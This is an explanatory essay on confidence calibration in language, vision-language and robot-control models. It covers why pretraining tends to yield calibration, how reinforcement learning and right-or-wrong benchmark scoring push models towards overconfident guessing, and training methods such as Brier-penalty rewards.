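A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. This makes the model a classifier of next tokens, but its users want to know how likely a whole answer is to be right. That probability is harder to obtain because many strings of tokens can express the same answer.

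### Three kinds of confidence

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model gives five different replies with these probabilities. Each city name counts as one token.

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.35 |
| It's Canberra | 0.25 |
| The capital is Canberra | 0.10 |
| Sydney | 0.25 |
| It's Sydney | 0.05 |

*Token confidence* is the probability a model assigns to a token given the text before it. When a model is asked for the capital of Australia, "Canberra" has a probability of 0.35 as the first word but 0.83 after "It's". Both could be well calibrated as predictions of the next word, but neither is the probability that Canberra is the capital. This problem does not arise in a multiple-choice test, where a single token such as "B" is the whole answer.

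A common shortcut for estimating confidence in a longer reply is to average the probabilities of all its tokens. Erol (2026) did this in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* for a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about photographs. The average stayed at about 0.999 throughout one test in which only 55.6% of the answers were correct.

*Sampled confidence* is the share of a model's repeated answers to a question that agree in meaning. In the example, it is 0.70 because 70% of the replies name Canberra. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measures it by using a second language model to reduce each reply to a short answer. Measuring sampled confidence requires running the model many times, and the result depends on the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, a 70–30 split between two one-word answers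 becomes 84–16, even though the model itself is unchanged. Nakkiran and colleagues sample at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities as they are.

*Stated confidence* is a number that the model writes, such as "95% sure". It requires only one run and works with commercial models that return only text. But the model learns from pretraining which numbers tend to appear in such phrases, and these may not match how often its own answers are right.

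### Why pretraining tends to give calibration

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. For open-ended questions, they had a model propose an answer and then measured the probability it assigned to that answer being true. The results improved when they first showed the model several of its own sampled answers. They also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. These predictions partly carried over to new tasks but were poorly calibrated there.

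OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model was well calibrated, but it became much less so after reinforcement learning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the charts showing this difference. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same contrast in newer models.

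Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy on the next token. A miscalibrated model could lower that loss with a simple adjustment, as Błasiok and colleagues had argued for classifiers. Nakkiran and colleagues apply the argument to meaning. Take all the questions on which a model's sampled confidence is 0.7, and suppose the favoured answer is right only 60% of the time. Multiply the probability of every reply that gives this answer by $s$, then rescale so that the total is one. The average loss changes by

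$$-0.6 \ln s + \ln(0.3 + 0.7s)$$

The slope of the loss at $s = 1$ is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, which is exactly the calibration gap, so a slightly smaller $s$ lowers the loss. The best value, 0.64, lowers the confidence to 0.6 and reduces the loss by about 0.02 per question. Kalai and colleagues use a similar calculation to explain why pretrained models are calibrated.

The adjustment has to begin with the first word, so the model can make it only if it can predict, before writing anything, how likely it is to arrive at each answer. This should be feasible for a reply of one word or one sentence, but much harder when the model reasons at length first, because the reasoning determines the answer.

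Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on four sets of questions, using several families of models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Pretrained models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned first. Models with further training were not reliably calibrated in any answer style. These results fit the theory well, but the theory still rests on Błasiok and colleagues' unproven assumption that training finds any easy improvement.

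### How rewards can damage it

When language models are trained to reason by reinforcement learning, a program usually checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Suppose a model's favoured answer is right 70% of the time and its second choice the other 30%. If the model samples the two in those proportions, its expected reward is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If it always gives the favoured answer, its expected reward is 0.70. Training therefore pushes the sampled confidence (the share of samples that give the favoured answer) towards 1, although that answer is still right only 70% of the time. The confidence a model states does not affect the reward, so training does not correct it.

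Mattei and Loureiro cite work that tries to restore calibration afterwards by fitting a temperature to labelled data. Users also adjust temperature by hand, but for a different purpose, to make a model's text more or less varied.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that confident false statements, often called hallucinations, originate in pretraining and that the way developers test models also encourages them. A calibrated model with no information about a person's birthday would spread its probability evenly over the year, so any date it named would almost certainly be wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already argued that models which predict text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. The newer paper's rule of thumb is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once,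 the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" to everything outside a small database, but its output would then no longer match the text it was trained on. Calibration in this sense applies to the probabilities of whole texts, and a calibrated model can still assert something it has little support for.

Later training could teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark every answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first abstains on the other 40, and the second guesses and gets 10 right. The second model scores 70 and the first scores 60, although the second gave 30 false answers.

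Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, a wrong one lose $k$ points, and "I don't know" earn nothing. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering pays when

$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

To make $t$ the threshold, the tester sets the penalty to $k = t/(1-t)$. This is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for 0.9. With a penalty of 1, the guessing model in the example scores 70 − 30 = 40, while the abstaining model still scores 60. Ordinary marking has no penalty, so even guessing a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, raises the expected score.

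The algebra is sound, but it shows only what a model that maximized its score would do. Kalai and colleagues did not show experimentally that new scoring rules reduce a model's false statements. Developers can also penalize wrong answers in training regardless of how public benchmarks score them, so benchmark scoring may matter less than the argument implies.

If a model's confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones, penalizing wrong answers will lead it to abstain on the wrong questions. A single threshold also tests very little, because at 0.5 a model answers whether its confidence is 0.6 or 0.99. Kalai and colleagues propose comparing accuracy and error rates across several thresholds, which would reveal the difference. They acknowledge that marking answers as right, wrong or "I don't know" works badly for long answers, since a biography with one false date counts the same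 as one with twenty.

### Paying for calibrated statements

A more direct approach is to have the model state a confidence and to reward it for being calibrated. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$c - (q - c)^2$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence $q = p$, because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. The expected reward is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. At $p = 0.7$, stating 0.7 gives an expected reward of 0.49, while stating 1 gives 0.40.

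The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier penalty. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence and receive no penalty. Log loss could not replace the Brier penalty, even alongside the correctness term. An answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with 30% confidence, would then receive −0.31 on average, less than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence.

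Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the answers to many questions were uncertain. The table compares the result with ordinary reward training on HotpotQA and six other question sets. The third row adds a second model of the same size, trained only to judge the first model's answers.

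| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets, accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a judging model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| The same, with token confidence | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 |
| Correctness reward and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

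After ordinary training, the model's accuracy was 63% and its ECE was 0.37, the same as its error rate, so it must have stated nearly complete confidence almost every time. The pretrained model's stated confidence was even more poorly calibrated, which shows that the calibration from pretraining does not extend to numerical confidence stated in text.

The Brier penalty nearly removed the calibration error on HotpotQA, with little loss of accuracy. On the other datasets the error was still 0.21, which is too high for setting a confidence threshold. Asking the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward.

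The main comparison omits a baseline that needs little compute, Platt scaling of the ordinary model's token confidence. That confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the new stated confidence did (AUROC of 0.72 against 0.69), so Platt scaling might have closed much of the gap in ECE on HotpotQA. On mathematics problems, the judging model matched the new method's ECE of 0.10 and had a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67).

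### Confidence before and after reasoning

A language model can state its confidence before reasoning, as an estimate of its chance of solving the problem, or after answering, as an estimate of the chance that its answer is correct. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to give both. Suppose the model solves a problem in six of eight attempts. The target for the first estimate is 0.75 in every attempt, because the model cannot tell before reasoning whether that attempt will succeed. The target for the second is 1 in the six successful attempts and 0 in the other two. Each estimate has its own Brier-style reward, in addition to the reward for a correct answer.

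They trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics problems. They tested the models on similar problems, graduate-level science (GPQA), trivia (TriviaQA) and obscure facts (SimpleQA), where accuracy was about 5%. The table gives the ECE of the confidence stated after the answer, or of the single stated confidence if there was only one. "Swapped targets" means that each of the two confidence values had the other's target.

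| Model and training | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, correctness only | 0.211 | 0.609 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
| 7B, Damani and colleagues' reward | 0.092 | 0.149 | 0.161 | 0.546 |
| 7B, CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |
| 7B, swapped targets | 0.024 | 0.123 | 0.128 | 0.529 |
| 30B, correctness only | 0.162 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
| 30B, Damani and colleagues' reward | 0.029 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.437 |
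| 30B, CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |
| 30B, swapped targets | 0.087 | 0.143 | 0.256 | 0.536 |

The results on unfamiliar questions are more convincing than those in the table's first column. Finlay and colleagues used the same 1,000 mathematics problems to choose which saved copy of each model to report, so that column probably overstates how well every method works. The swapped version did worse on every unfamiliar set, which supports matching each number to its own target. But on SimpleQA, even the best method left the models far too confident about facts they mostly got wrong.

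A method can also have a low ECE while barely separating correct answers from incorrect ones. One competing method, which asked for confidence only before reasoning, had an ECE of 0.023 on mathematics with the larger model, but its AUROC was 0.508 because it gave nearly every problem the same confidence.

Reasoning changed the stated confidence only slightly. On the unfamiliar sets, the smaller CALIBER model's confidence rose by an average of 5 percentage points when its answer was right and fell by an average of 4 when its answer was wrong.

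### Questions about images

A model that answers questions about images can fail because it misreads the image or because it reasons badly. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) trains a model to state separate confidences in its reading of the image and in its reasoning, then combines them with the harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower number than to the higher one. For example, a visual confidence of 0.3 and a reasoning confidence of 0.9 give 0.45.

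Nobody has labelled whether the model saw each image correctly, so Xiao and colleagues use a substitute. They hide 80% of the image and measure how much the token probabilities in the model's description change. A large change suggests that the description depends on the image, and low entropy suggests that the model assigns most of its probability to one interpretation. They combine the change and the entropy into a score, and reward the model when its visual confidence matches that score.

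Splitting the confidence in two and adding a visual score to training lowered the average ECE of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL from 0.421 to 0.098 on 13 benchmarks. Damani and colleagues' reward reached 0.167. Accuracy was also higher, at 72.7% against 70.4%. Without the visual score, splitting the confidence gave an ECE of 0.164, hardly better than Damani and colleagues' reward, so the extra training signal matters more than the format.

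A further test removed the images from questions that depend on them. The original model's average confidence fell only from 0.93 to 0.70. It fell from 0.94 to 0.53 with Damani and colleagues' reward, and from 0.83 to 0.22 with the new method. The substitute score is still imperfect, with an AUROC of 0.75 for separating correct image descriptions from wrong ones, as judged by another language model.

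### Commercial models

All of these training experiments used fairly small models. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured the stated confidence of OpenAI's commercial models in May 2025. The table shows two of its benchmarks, MMMU-Pro (university-level questions with images) and MathVision (visual mathematics).

| Model | MMMU-Pro accuracy | ECE | MathVision accuracy | ECE |
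|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7% | 0.047 | 56.0% | 0.111 |
| o4-mini | 68.7% | 0.174 | 52.4% | 0.327 |
| o1 | 70.4% | 0.245 | 51.0% | 0.447 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 0.321 | 43.0% | 0.535 |

The first three are reasoning models, which developers train heavily with reinforcement learning, yet they were better calibrated than GPT-4.1. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always make stated confidence less calibrated, and its effect probably depends on what the developer rewards. Xuan and colleagues attribute the better calibration of o3 and o4-mini to their ability to reason with images, but the models differ in too many undisclosed ways to isolate a cause.

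Calibration also depended on the form of the question. GPT-4.1's ECE was 0.007 when it received mathematical functions as formulas and 0.111 when it received the same functions as graphs. For o3, the figures were 0.075 and 0.088.

These numbers are from spring 2025. OpenAI has since released several generations of newer models, so the numbers do not measure how well the leading models of December 2026 are calibrated.

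### Robots that estimate their own success

A system that acts over many steps needs to estimate whether it will complete the whole task. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) studied this in models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. One of these models, OpenVLA, splits each movement into seven parts, such as wrist rotation and gripper opening, and chooses a token for each. Zollo and Zemel used the average probability of the tokens chosen before the first movement as the model's confidence that the task would succeed.

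The evaluation covered four models and some compressed versions, in 22 combinations of model and task group with 500 simulated trials each. OpenVLA completed 88% of the tasks that involved putting objects in a basket, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.060. This is a good result, because even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.04 by chance with 500 trials and 12 bins. On longer tasks, OpenVLA succeeded only 53% of the time and had an ECE of 0.381, which implies an average confidence of about 90%. Another model, NORA, completed 96% of its basket tasks with an ECE of 0.210. Most of that error has to be underconfidence, because NORA failed so rarely.

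OpenVLA's calibration improved until about halfway through a task and then levelled off or worsened, probably because its token probabilities measure confidence only in the next movement. If the robot has already failed the task by knocking over a bottle, the model may still assign a high probability to the robot's next movement.

Zollo and Zemel tried two corrections that take little compute. Averaging the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction lowered OpenVLA's ECE from 0.088 to 0.053 on one group of tasks and from 0.151 to 0.116 on another. Fitting a separate Platt correction to each part of the movement also worked better than fitting one to the average. Both tests took place in simulation, on tasks like those in the training data. Calibration could be much worse on a physical robot, which also has to deal with worn parts, delays and unfamiliar rooms.
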